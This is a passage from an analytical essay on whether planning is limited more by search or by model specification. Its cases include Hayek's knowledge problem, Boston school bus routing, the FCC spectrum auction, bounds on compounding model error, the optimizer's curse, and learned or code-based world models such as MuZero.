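In a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), he writes that planning works when planners have good data, an unambiguous objective and a problem of limited scope, and that the limit on scope will rise with computing power. We can't tell from the Soviet record whether limited computing power or a poorly specified problem would have done more harm, because the government never came close to trying Kantorovich's scheme.

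### Can a machine collect what people know?

Hayek's objection to central planning would apply even if the planner had a free and infinitely fast computer. Much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as which ship is about to sail half empty or which machine is standing idle. He argues that statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central office because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and the right decision may depend on those differences. The knowledge also goes out of date within a day. Hayek therefore wants to leave decisions to the person on the spot and have that person learn about conditions elsewhere from prices. If a tin mine closes, most users of tin see a higher price and use less without ever hearing of the mine.

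Markets may also need less search. Shalizi cites work by Rob Axtell in which people who trade in pairs come close to a set of equilibrium prices in a time proportional to $n^2$. An economy a thousand times larger would take a million times as long, compared with 30 billion times as long for the planner. The outcome depends on who trades with whom first, so it is not the planner's optimum. But because markets may have this advantage in search, their success over planning is, by itself, weak evidence that specification was the planners' main problem.

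Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI is removing Hayek's obstacle. They describe a firm with a headquarters and local managers who know their neighbourhoods. If a manager cannot pass that knowledge on to headquarters, the firm does better when she also owns the shop, because she then has more to gain from learning what her customers like. In their model, this is true even if headquarters can process unlimited information.

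But software can now read old paper records, pick up a skilled worker's habits from recordings, and find patterns in sales data that no person would notice. Once the knowledge can travel, processing power starts to matter. With $N$ shops, of which headquarters can keep track of $K$, central control is better if

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the factor by which coordination from headquarters multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and $\alpha$ is the share of the uncoordinated return that she could earn alone. With 100 shops, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 and a headquarters that can keep track of 50 shops, this guarantees an advantage to central control only when $\lambda$ is above 2.4. If headquarters can keep track of all 100, $\lambda$ only has to be above 1.2.

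In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, extra processing power does nothing for central control until someone finds a way to extract shop managers' knowledge, which is roughly the bottleneck thesis. But this result follows largely from their assumption that a shop is worthless without its manager's knowledge. A real headquarters could run a shop passably with a rough idea of local tastes.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence that local knowledge can be centralized includes two retailers. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system to tell each store when to mix dough, which varieties to push and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central managers began deciding what each store would stock. In both cases, a central office learned what shopkeepers used to know. But both firms bought and sold at market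 prices, and Davidson (2024) argues in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* that planning inside a company works only because outside markets supply those prices. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect centralized planning to have trouble with rare situations, unusual tastes and contingencies that nobody can list in advance. They add that local decisions may be better in turbulent periods, which is when a strategist would most want help.

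The knowledge may not flow to the centre at all. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that a franchise's headquarters has hard-won knowledge about marketing and supply chains, and that AI could make this knowledge available to a single restaurant owner. The direction hardly matters for the bottleneck thesis, because AI would still make a good model easier to obtain, though for different people.

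A more serious reply is that some of the knowledge does not exist yet. Davidson distinguishes information, which somebody already has and a machine can gather, from knowledge that is created only when people act. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a paper on AI legislation, gives the example of how much fire insurance to take out on a newly bought house. Nobody knew the amount until the buyer decided. This example seems weak, since an insurer with records of similar buyers could probably have guessed the amount quite closely.

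The Walkman is a better example. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, Sony's surveys repeatedly found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979. If people wanted a Walkman only after they had seen one, no survey, however large, could have supplied that demand to a planner's model. We can't infer from one famous success how often such surveys are right, and a machine could also launch a product and watch what happens. The case supports premise B3, that someone or something has to collect certain facts from the world as events unfold, but it doesn't show that a human must do it.

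Cosmos Institute argues for the stronger conclusion that only a person embedded in a situation can notice when the existing categories no longer fit it. Its main example is an imagined bank manager who senses that something is wrong during a loan meeting. It also admits that driving was once a standard example of a skill that could not be put into words, and that cars now drive themselves.

### Boston's buses

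Shalizi's conditions for successful planning are easier to meet in a single city. School districts save money by using each bus several times in a morning. Suppose three schools need ten buses each and every run takes less than an hour. If all three start at 8:30, the district needs thirty buses. If they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, it needs ten. *Optimizing schools’ start time and bus routes*, by Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, addresses the full problem, in which the planner must estimate the bus costs of each timetable and reconcile them with other goals. The search is hard because a hundred schools with three possible start times allow about $5 \times 10^{47}$ timetables, and estimating the cost of any one of them requires working out the bus routes.

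*Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* describes an algorithm that assigns pupils to stops, connects the stops into routes and matches vehicles to the routes. Boston used the algorithm two years in a row and cut its bus fleet by 7 percent in the summer of 2017.

The district withdrew the new 2017 timetable before it took effect, after parents objected, but K-12 Dive reports that the MIT team kept working on the buses. Parents elsewhere have fought similar changes because of concerns about after-school activities, transport and meals. Bertsimas later said that "it is hard to see the big picture" when a change hurts your own children.

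The two cases are useful to compare because they involved the same city and the same researchers. When the old start times were kept, nearly everyone could agree that fewer buses were better, and better search saved money. Choosing new start times required someone to decide how many buses an hour of a seven-year-old's sleep is worth, and more computing power would not have answered that question.

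It is unclear whether the withdrawal supports the bottleneck thesis. The model left out the constraint that parents had to accept the result, but the same could be said of any rejected plan, and the thesis can't be tested if every rejection counts as a missing constraint. People who lose from a change often fight harder than people who gain, and they might have blocked even a timetable based on perfect knowledge of what each family wanted. In that case the obstacle was political, and neither a better model nor a better search would have removed it. Separating the two explanations would require redoing the timetable with better data on families' arrangements and seeing whether the opposition shrank.

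### The spectrum auction

The closest real-world example of the test comes from American television. Local stations held radio frequencies that were worth more to mobile internet companies, but private deals were nearly impossible because a mobile company needs a large continuous block, and every station in the block could hold out for an enormous price. In 2012 Congress changed the problem by guaranteeing each station its coverage area but not its existing channel, so the regulator could move a station that held out to another channel instead of buying its frequencies.

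Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal (2017) report in *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation* that the designers also had to decide which goods to sell, in what quantities, and even some of the objectives. These decisions let the designers make their world easier to plan in, as a warehouse owner does by putting barcode tags on the floor, but a general cannot make an enemy easier to plan against in this way.

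The regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), ran the auction from March 2016 to April 2017. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues describe how it worked in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design*. The FCC offered each station a price for its licence and lowered the offers round by round. A station that refused stayed on the air. Before processing a station's answer, the FCC's software checked whether that station could still fit into the remaining channels, without interference, alongside the stations that had already refused. If the software found no way to fit it in, the station's price was frozen. Stations whose prices were still frozen at the end sold their licences at those prices. The FCC paid the stations $10.05 billion and sold the cleared frequencies for $19.8 billion.

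Whether a set of stations fits is a yes-or-no question with many forbidden combinations, so it suits a SAT solver. *Solving the Station Repacking Problem* (Fréchette, Newman and Leyton-Brown, 2016) reports that mixed-integer programming, a standard method for scheduling and routing, could not reliably handle the national problem. The researchers spent several years on a SAT-based checker, which the FCC adopted. If the checker could not answer a question within a minute, the station's price froze even if there was a place for it, so a slower checker would have cost the government money.

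After the auction, Leyton-Brown and colleagues simulated it repeatedly, changing one element at a time. When they replaced the custom checker with the best off-the-shelf one, average costs and the total value of the stations that left the air both rose by more than 20 percent. This comparison covers the search half of the test, using a better program instead of a faster computer.

For the other half, they changed the description of the deal. Leaving out the VHF channels, which are less desirable but gave stations another place to go, raised costs by 20 to 30 percent. They also compared the FCC's procedure, in which the FCC found out by trial how many channels it could afford to clear, with an imaginary auction in which that number was known from the start. Not knowing the number in advance raised average costs by 4 to 50 percent, depending on the set-up.

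A better solver and a better specification were worth roughly the same here, which suggests that search still matters. The comparison is rough because adding the VHF channels gave the auction more options, which is different from making a model more accurate. The simulated stations also answered every offer honestly and without looking ahead.

The FCC made lower opening offers to stations with fewer viewers. Whether this raised or lowered costs depended entirely on what the stations were worth to their owners. In simulations with one set of assumed values, the practice raised costs by 5 percent, while with another set, dropping it raised them by 39 percent (both with the VHF channels included). The FCC could not have learned which set was right by running more simulations.

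The assumption of honest answers is reasonable for an owner with one station. Milgrom and Segal prove in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* that such an owner cannot gain by bluffing in an auction of this type, as long as the only choice is whether to sell. The proof does not cover owners of several stations.

Suppose four stations all interfere with one another and two channels remain, so the government must buy two stations. They are worth $10 million, $7 million, $5 million and $4 million to their owners. If everyone bids honestly, the owners of the two most valuable stations drop out as the price falls, and the other two stations sell for $7 million each. Now suppose one company owns the two least valuable stations and keeps the $5 million one out of the auction. That station takes a channel, the $10 million station takes the other, and the price freezes at $10 million.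 The company ends up with $10 million and a station worth $5 million, which is better than the $14 million it would have received for selling both. The government pays $20 million instead of $14 million, and the $7 million station goes off the air instead of the $5 million one.

Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025) show in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* that owners of several stations had this incentive in the real auction. Using estimates of what the stations were worth, Doraszelski and colleagues calculate that withholding increased payouts by 13.5 to 42.4 percent. These figures come from a different simulation from the one behind the checker's 20 percent, so they cannot be compared directly with it. But even a perfect checker would have done nothing about withholding, because the formula it solves includes stations and channels but does not include who owns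 the stations.

Even if the FCC had known about the trick, it would have had to change the rules to stop it. An earlier version of the same research suggested limiting how companies with several stations could take part. Whether the FCC could have imposed such limits is partly a political question, since the auction depended on broadcasters volunteering to sell.

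## Planning with an inaccurate model

The FCC's software had an exact list of which stations would interfere with one another, but most planners have to work from slightly wrong numbers. Model error is the gap between what a model predicts and what happens. Small errors build up over a long plan, and a search for the best-looking plan tends to pick one whose results the model overestimates. This overestimation gets worse as the search gets stronger, so searching harder can produce a worse plan.

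### Small errors over a long plan

Suppose a café orders bread every day, and each order is worth one unit to the bakery. The bakery's owner values later orders a little less, so she multiplies the value of an order $t$ days away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the orders continue forever, their total value is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 units if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 units if it is 0.99. The same expression gives a rough planning horizon, the number of steps ahead for which a planner counts consequences, which is about 10 or 100 days here.

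The café will never leave, but the owner's model gives it a 1 percent chance each day of cancelling for good. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, this error lowers the account's estimated value from 10 units to about 9.2, a drop of 8 percent. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the estimate falls from 100 to about 50. The same small error therefore distorts the estimate much more over a long horizon.

The simulation lemma, which goes back to work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, limits how large such a gap can be. It applies to a fixed decision rule $\pi$, a mapping from what an agent has observed to what it does, such as "fill every order". Let $T(s'|s,a)$ be the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and let $\hat T(s'|s,a)$ be the model's probability. The transition error $\epsilon$ is the largest total difference between them for any state and action:

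$$\epsilon = \max_{s,a} \sum_{s'} \left|\hat T(s'|s,a) - T(s'|s,a)\right|.$$

In the café example $\epsilon$ is 0.02, because the model puts one percentage point too much on cancelling and one too little on staying. Suppose the model has the rewards right and they lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Write $V^\pi(s)$ for the discounted value of following the rule from state $s$ in the real world, and $\hat V^\pi(s)$ for its value in the model. Then, in a form that follows from a lemma proved by Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*,

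$$\left|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)\right| \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon\,R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

A single wrong prediction can move at most $\epsilon/2$ of the probability from the best possible future, worth $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, to a worthless one. This accounts for one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the other arises because such an error can occur at every step.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon$ at 0.02, the bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, it is 99 out of a possible 100, which guarantees almost nothing. If a rule's value in the model is 50, its real value could be anything from 0 to 100 under the lemma.

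This is a worst-case bound, and over long horizons even the worst case is milder than the bound. No error of this size can do more damage than the café's imaginary cancellation, which makes a difference of 50, and most do much less. If the model wrongly included a 1 percent chance each day that the café would skip that day's order, the account's estimated value would be 99 instead of 100. The damage depends on whether a mistake about one day changes all the days after it. In routine scheduling it usually doesn't, but a general who misjudges one battle may lose the army he needs for the rest of the war.

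The lemma applies to a fixed decision rule, but a planner has to choose one. Jiang and colleagues show that the rule that performs best in the model falls short of the best rule in reality by at most twice the largest gap between any rule's value in the model and its true value. The factor is two because the model may overestimate the chosen rule's value and underestimate the best rule's value, each by up to that gap.

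### Search favours overrated plans

A planner that compares many options tends to choose one that it has overrated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and argued that decision analysts did not appreciate it.

The proof is short. Let option $i$ have true value $\mu_i$ and estimated value $V_i$, and suppose every estimate is right on average. Let $c$ be the option with the highest estimate, which the planner chooses, and let $b$ be the option that is truly best. Then $V_c \ge V_b$, because the planner chose $c$, and $\mu_c \le \mu_b$, because $b$ is the best. Subtracting gives

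$$V_c - \mu_c \ge V_b - \mu_b.$$

The right-hand side is zero on average, so the left-hand side, the planner's disappointment, is zero or more on average. It is more than zero if the planner sometimes picks the wrong option. This can happen even when every estimate is unbiased.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that $n$ options are all worth exactly 0 and that each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking option will, on average, appear to be worth

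$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $x$. This comes to about 1.5 for 10 options, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. A planner that searches more widely finds more impressive plans, and in this example all the improvement is an illusion.

Disappointment isn't the same as a bad decision. When all the options are worth 0, it doesn't matter which one the planner picks. When the options differ, even noisy estimates help. Suppose there are three options with true values of −1, 0 and 1, and the same noise as before. The planner picks the best one 73 percent of the time. It expects about 1.2 and gets about 0.7, while a random choice would average 0. (The difference is 0.54. The original paper had put it at 0.22, and Smith and Winkler (2007) issued a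 correction after a consultant spotted an error in their simulation.)

Extra search does real harm when the planner compares its best-looking plan with a safe alternative. Suppose a general can stay put, which is worth 0, or attack, and every possible attack is really worth −1. His estimates have the same noise as before, and he attacks if any plan looks better than staying put. He attacks 16 percent of the time if he considers one plan and 82 percent of the time if he considers 10. With 1,000 plans, he is almost certain to attack. Extra search power has made the real outcome worse, so $V(m,c')-V(m,c)$ is negative in the notation of the last section's test.

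Assuming that errors are independent overstates the effect. Attack plans based on the same map share its mistakes. A mistake that makes all of them look better by the same amount doesn't change which one looks best, though it can still make attacking look better than waiting.

### Why a worse model calls for a shorter horizon

If errors build up over time, a planner with a poor model might do better by ignoring the distant future, even if it cares about the distant future. Jiang and colleagues proved a result of this kind. They distinguish the discount factor that measures success, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, from a smaller one, $\gamma$, that the planner uses in its calculations. The planner knows the rewards and has estimated the transition probabilities from $n$ observations of every action in every state. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the value it loses by planning this way is at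 most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of decision rules that could be best under some set of transition probabilities.

The left-hand term is the loss from short-sighted planning. It disappears when $\gamma$ equals $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ and grows as $\gamma$ falls and the planning horizon gets shorter. The right-hand term is the loss from model error, which shrinks quickly as the horizon gets shorter. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ from 10,000 to 100. An intermediate horizon is usually best. With more data (larger $n$), the loss from model error falls and the best horizon gets longer.

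The count $|\Pi_\gamma|$ connects this result to the optimizer's curse. If a planner counts only the immediate reward, its one candidate rule, apart from ties, is to take the largest reward available. With a longer horizon, more rules could be best. In a problem with 10 states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible rules can be best for a large enough $\gamma$. A longer horizon therefore gives the planner more rules whose value it could overestimate. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting in statistics, where a flexible curve fits the noise in a small sample.

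The bound shows the direction of the effect but is far too loose to set a horizon. For a problem of that size, with $\gamma$ at 0.99 and a 5 percent chance of failure, the bound on the loss from model error stays above 100, the largest loss possible, until the planner has about 250,000 observations of each action in each state. The effect appeared in experiments with far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states, two actions and $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ at 0.99, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short runs of experience. The best $\gamma$ for planning rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of only two or three steps.

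Random problems probably make short planning horizons look better than they are. When every state has its own reward and actions move the agent around at random, little depends on a long chain of steps. A war or a product launch may yield no reward until the end, so a planner that looks only three steps ahead would never start one. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identified features of a problem that limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate. Some of these features depend only on the rewards, and others only on how actions lead from one state to another.

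A short horizon can also work better when search is limited, even with a perfect model. In another of the 2015 experiments, the planner had an exact simulator of a rover looking for valuable rocks, but it could simulate only a limited number of possible futures before each move. It did best with an intermediate horizon, which grew longer as the number of simulated futures rose from 5,000 to 100,000. This suggests that the best horizon depends on search power as well as on the model.

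A planner can choose its horizon by testing. Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, planned with two and checked the result against the third. The horizons they chose this way did nearly as well as the best fixed horizon at every sample size. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) varies the horizon from one state to another, according to how much error the model accumulates nearby. Both methods need a lot of real experience to check the model against, and a government planning for a war that has never happened has very little.

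### Two experiments with learned models

Two papers from 2026 tested how far ahead a program should plan when it has learned its model from experience. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a planner for simulated robots. At each step, the planner generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, carries out the first action of the best one and starts again. It normally looks six steps ahead. The paper varied only this planning horizon and kept the trained model the same.

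| Task | Best horizon | Change in score from looking 20 steps ahead instead of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 12 | +4.8% |
| Make a two-legged cheetah run | 14 | −8.8% |
| Spin an object with a finger | 6 | −85.8% |
| Reach a target with an arm | 6 | −16.3% |

The longer plans also took three to five times as long to compute. The paper attributes the lower scores to prediction errors that compound. In the finger task, the prediction error 20 steps ahead was 16 times the error three steps ahead. But the error also rose more than ninefold in the pole task, where 20-step plans did slightly better than six-step ones. Weak search may also have contributed, because the program sampled the same number of candidate plans at every horizon, and a fixed number covers a far smaller share of the possible plans when each has 20 steps.

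A planner can tolerate a good deal of error if it ranks its options correctly. The HaM-World paper tests its planner and a rival, TD-MPC2, on the same 64 candidate plans in each of 600 situations. HaM-World's top choice was the best plan only 33 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for TD-MPC2, but HaM-World's choices led to clearly higher scores. This supports premise T2 of the transfer argument, that a planner only has to be better than its competitors.

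However, more accurate predictions do not always produce better plans. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) rebuilt LeWorldModel, a program that learns to predict how a scene will change, and tested three trained versions of it, two of Singh's own and one from the program's creators. In the test, a dot has to reach a goal in two rooms joined by a door. Near goals were 25 frames ahead in a recorded run, and far goals were 100. A one-step error of 1 means that the model predicts no better than assuming nothing moves.

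| One-step error | Near goals reached | Far goals reached in 50 steps | Far goals reached in 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random moves | 18% | 0% | 2% |

The more accurate models produced better plans for near goals, but the least accurate model produced much better plans than the others for far goals. With 50 steps allowed, the two more accurate models overshot so badly that they finished farther from the goal, on average, than random moves did.

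This is a small experiment, with three versions of one program, one task and 50 attempts in each condition. The least accurate version also predicted from one past frame instead of three, which could explain the result. Singh suggests that sharper predictions led the planner to choose extreme actions, but did not test this. He also reports that a 39-point effect he had found in a carefully designed test of one version of the program disappeared in another version. The experiment does show that a model can be more accurate one step ahead and still be worse for planning toward a distant goal. This complicates the advice to improve the model before the search, because someone has to decide which predictions need improving.

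### Planning again after each step

HaM-World carries out the first step of its plan, observes the result and plans again, which is called replanning. Control engineers have used replanning since the late 1970s, when Jacques Richalet and colleagues developed what became model predictive control for industrial processes. Because the controller measures the real state at every step, it doesn't carry the last step's prediction errors into its next plan.

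The bakery's railway crossing shows how much replanning can help. Suppose the crossing is two minutes from the bakery, and the driver sets out for café C every morning without knowing how often the barrier is down. If it is up, the round takes 52 minutes. If it is down, he turns back and follows the order B, C, A, reaching C just in time at 7:29, and the round takes 64 minutes. If the barrier were down every morning, he would lose four minutes a day compared with the best plan, which is to follow B, C, A from the start. Without replanning, he would lose the equivalent of 32 minutes a day.

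Now suppose the crossing is five minutes away. If the driver turns back and goes via B, he reaches C at 7:35, after the deadline. Turning back takes the equivalent of 95 minutes in all, compared with 92 for waiting at the barrier, so replanning doesn't help. Replanning works only if the planner detects the problem while it still has a good alternative. It therefore suits a factory controller with a sensor and a valve much better than a general whose landing craft are already at sea.

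Replanning does not remove the need to choose a horizon either. HaM-World replanned at every step and still did much worse in the finger task when it looked 20 steps ahead, because each new plan was again based on doubtful predictions. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues, 2026) simulated batteries that buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, replanning as new forecasts arrive. For every type of battery, the best horizon became shorter as the forecasts became less certain. A battery that charges quickly can finish a cycle before the forecasts go far wrong, but a slow one must be scheduled hours ahead, so it is more exposed to bad forecasts. National strategy often resembles the slow battery, since warships and alliances take years to build.

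Too little replanning may have contributed to LeWorldModel's overshooting. The program planned five blocks of actions at a time and carried out all five before checking the result. Singh also did not test whether more frequent checks would have helped.

### Preparing for error in advance

When replanning would come too late, a planner can choose a plan that does tolerably well even if the model is wrong. Robust optimization formalizes this. The planner lists a set $U$ of models that might be true and chooses the plan $x$ whose worst result is best:

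$$\max_x \; \min_{m \in U} \; V(x,m).$$

In the bakery van example without the option of turning back, suppose the owner knows only that the barrier is down on somewhere between none and half of all mornings. The order C, B, A could then average anything from 52 to 72 minutes, while B, C, A always takes 60, so B, C, A is the robust choice. If the barrier is really down on one morning in twenty, C, B, A would have averaged 54 minutes, six fewer than the robust choice. If the owner could rule out any figure above 15 percent, C, B, A would average at most 58 minutes and would become the robust choice. The answer depends on which set of frequencies somebody specifies as possible. A set that is too narrow gives false security, and one wide enough to include every disaster may make it best to send out no deliveries at all.

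Planning for many possible models also takes more computation than planning for one. de-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues note that the computation needed by advanced methods for handling uncertainty often rises steeply with the planning horizon, and that companies frequently reject these methods for that reason. A planner with a doubtful model may therefore need more search than one with an exact model, so better solvers can partly make up for a poor specification.

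A less drastic remedy is to mark down uncertain estimates. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian version that they call "disciplined skepticism". The planner starts with a view of what options like these are usually worth and moves each estimate towards it. If true values vary around a mean $\mu_0$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and the estimate $V_i$ has noise with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the adjusted estimate is

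$$\mu_0 + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}\,(V_i-\mu_0).$$

With $\mu_0 = 0$ and $\tau = 1$, a novel plan's estimated value of 3, with noise of 2, drops to 0.6. A familiar plan's estimated value of 2, with noise of 0.5, drops only to 1.6, so the familiar plan becomes the better choice.

This adjustment also helps the general who considered 1,000 attacks, if he knows how noisy his estimates are. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one published a year later both use hierarchical analysis, in which the planner can learn $\mu_0$ and $\tau$ from the whole set of options. The general's 1,000 estimates would average about −1 and vary no more than they would from noise alone. He would conclude that the attacks are all about equally bad and decide not to attack, and considering more plans would have made him more sure of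 that conclusion.

If he thought his estimates were twice as precise as they are, he would attribute three-quarters of the variation to real differences between the plans. The best-looking attack would still seem to be worth about 1.4 after the adjustment, and he would go ahead. The optimizer's curse therefore doesn't put a fixed limit on what search can achieve. But to avoid it, a planner needs a good estimate of its own errors, which it can get only by comparing earlier predictions with what happened.

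A simpler method penalizes uncertainty by choosing the plan with the highest $V_i - k\sigma_i$. With $k = 1$, the novel plan scores 1 and the familiar plan 1.5, so the planner again chooses the familiar one. The penalty guards against plans that look good only because the planner knows little about them, but it also counts against new plans that really are good. If the same choice will come up many times, it can be worth trying the uncertain plan once to learn how good it is. Some learning programs therefore add a bonus for uncertainty.

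## Machines that build their own models

In most of the cases so far, people either wrote the model themselves or decided what it should predict and had a program fill in the numbers. If a program could build the whole model, a planner could use computing power to improve its model as well as its search, and specification would no longer be a separate bottleneck. Premise T4 of the transfer argument, that a machine can obtain a good enough model of the real world, depends on how much of the model-building a program can do.

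### Learning a game without its rules

AlphaZero used the rules of chess at three points in its search: to work out the position after a move, to list the legal replies and to recognize the end of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all three with a neural network. Their program, MuZero, learns three functions:

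$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

The function $h$ turns the program's observations $o_1,\dots,o_t$, such as the latest board positions, into a list of numbers $s^0$. The function $g$ takes such a list and a possible move $a^k$ and outputs a new list and the reward $r^k$ that the move would earn. Like AlphaZero's network, the function $f$ outputs a probability $p^k$ for each next move and an estimate $v^k$ of the final result, but it reads the list instead of the board. By applying $g$ repeatedly, the program can look many moves ahead without playing them on the board.

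In a board game, MuZero runs 800 of these look-aheads before each move. Each one follows a promising line of play, with a bonus for moves the program has rarely tried, and adds one new position at the end. MuZero then picks a move, favouring those it examined most often. It learns from its own games much as AlphaZero did, except that it feeds five of the actual moves through $g$ and learns to predict rewards as well as moves and results at every step. Training adjusts all three functions together.

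In this training, the list of numbers has to support good predictions of rewards, results and moves, but it doesn't have to describe the board. A similar model for the bakery would predict arrival times and ignore the scenery. MuZero's model learns to predict the quantities that the search uses, which is one answer to the problem in Singh's experiment, where better predictions of the next frame sometimes led to worse plans. But the model may be of little use for any other purpose. If the aim changed from winning to keeping both bishops for as long as possible, the model might lack information needed for planning.

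MuZero is still given the list of possible actions, the legal moves in the current position (though not in the future positions it searches), and the score. A program containing the true rules also carries out every move in its training games. Of the five features that well-specified problems share, MuZero does without only the exact simulator, and only during search. It still relies on a closed list of actions, free resets, easy scoring and stable rules.

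With this help, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, although it used a smaller network for each position it examined. Schrittwieser and colleagues also varied the amount of search while holding the trained model fixed, which is half of the test for whether search or specification limits a planner. In Go, MuZero played as well with its learned model as with a perfect one, even when it searched for ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. On 57 Atari video games, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 look-aheads. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate there than in Go. That explanation would fit the bottleneck thesis, but they did not test it, and the network already played well with almost no search, so there may have been little left to gain.

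MuZero set a record on Atari, beating the previous best program in 42 of the 57 games. It used 20 billion frames of play, or more than ten years at the normal 60 frames a second. A second version, which reused old games to learn more from them, needed only 200 million frames, or 39 days. Its median score was 731 percent of a human tester's, compared with 2,041 percent for the full version. Both versions predict a single outcome for each action, and neither handles games like poker, where players hide their cards.

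### Models written as program code

A person can start playing a new board game by reading the rules, without years of practice. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had a language model read a game's rules and write them as a Python program, which an ordinary game-playing search could then use.

The language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the rules in English and records of five games between players who moved at random. It wrote functions that list the legal moves, update the position, work out what each player can see, recognize the end of the game and award the points. Lehrach and colleagues turned every move in the five records into a test. If the code predicted the wrong next position or crashed, the language model received the error message and tried again. This continued until the code passed every test or the language model had used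 up its 500 attempts.

The method worked for all five games in which players see everything, including backgammon and a generalized version of chess that Lehrach and colleagues invented. Results varied more in the five games with hidden information. The table shows the average number of calls to the language model and the accuracy of the finished code on 10,000 moves from new games.

| Game | Calls to the language model | Moves predicted correctly |
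|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 4.4 | 99.8% |
| Quadranto (invented for the study) | 6 | 100% |
| Bargaining | 23 | 98.3% |
| Hand of war (invented for the study) | 144 | 98.1% |
| Gin rummy | 500 | 74.6% |

For gin rummy, the paper's text gives 79 percent. Lehrach and colleagues blame the game's scoring, which has several stages that depend on one another. The records used for these results also revealed the cards players had hidden during the game, which made the code easier to test.

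The finished programs then played 100 matches against each opponent. In the five games where both players could see everything, search with the machine-written rules was neither clearly better nor clearly worse than the same search with the true rules. It beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which played without search, in all five. Over all ten games it beat or matched Gemini in nine, including gin rummy, where its code was faulty, because Gemini played that game very badly and often forfeited.

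Once the model was right, giving search more computing time improved play, as expected from T1 and T3. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same advantage, that search can start without training first, and the same condition, that the code must have the rules right.

This is good evidence against the harder-part version of the bottleneck thesis, which holds that describing a problem is harder than solving it. For a board game, a machine can now do most of the describing in a few minutes. But the language model was translating one full specification into another, because people who knew the game completely had already written its rulebook, and nobody can write a rulebook like that for a future war.

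### When a translation is almost right

Routing and scheduling solvers also need descriptions such as "café C must have its bread by 7:30" translated into equations. Language models can attempt this, as they do with the rules of a game. Lehrach and colleagues describe an earlier system that turned written descriptions of games into a form that game-theory software could analyse, but it was tested only on games with up to 25 decision points.

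Mistakes in a translation can be hard to spot. Suppose a language model writes equations for the original bakery round but leaves out the deadline. Two orders, A, B, C and C, B, A, then tie at 52 minutes, and the solver may return either. The correct equations also give 52 minutes, so an examiner who checked only the total time against an answer key would mark the faulty translation as correct, even though it might send the van to café C two minutes late. If the answer key left out a requirement, the examiner would mark correct translations as wrong. A high score on such problems is therefore weaker evidence of correct translation than it seems, unless somebody has checked both the equations and the key.

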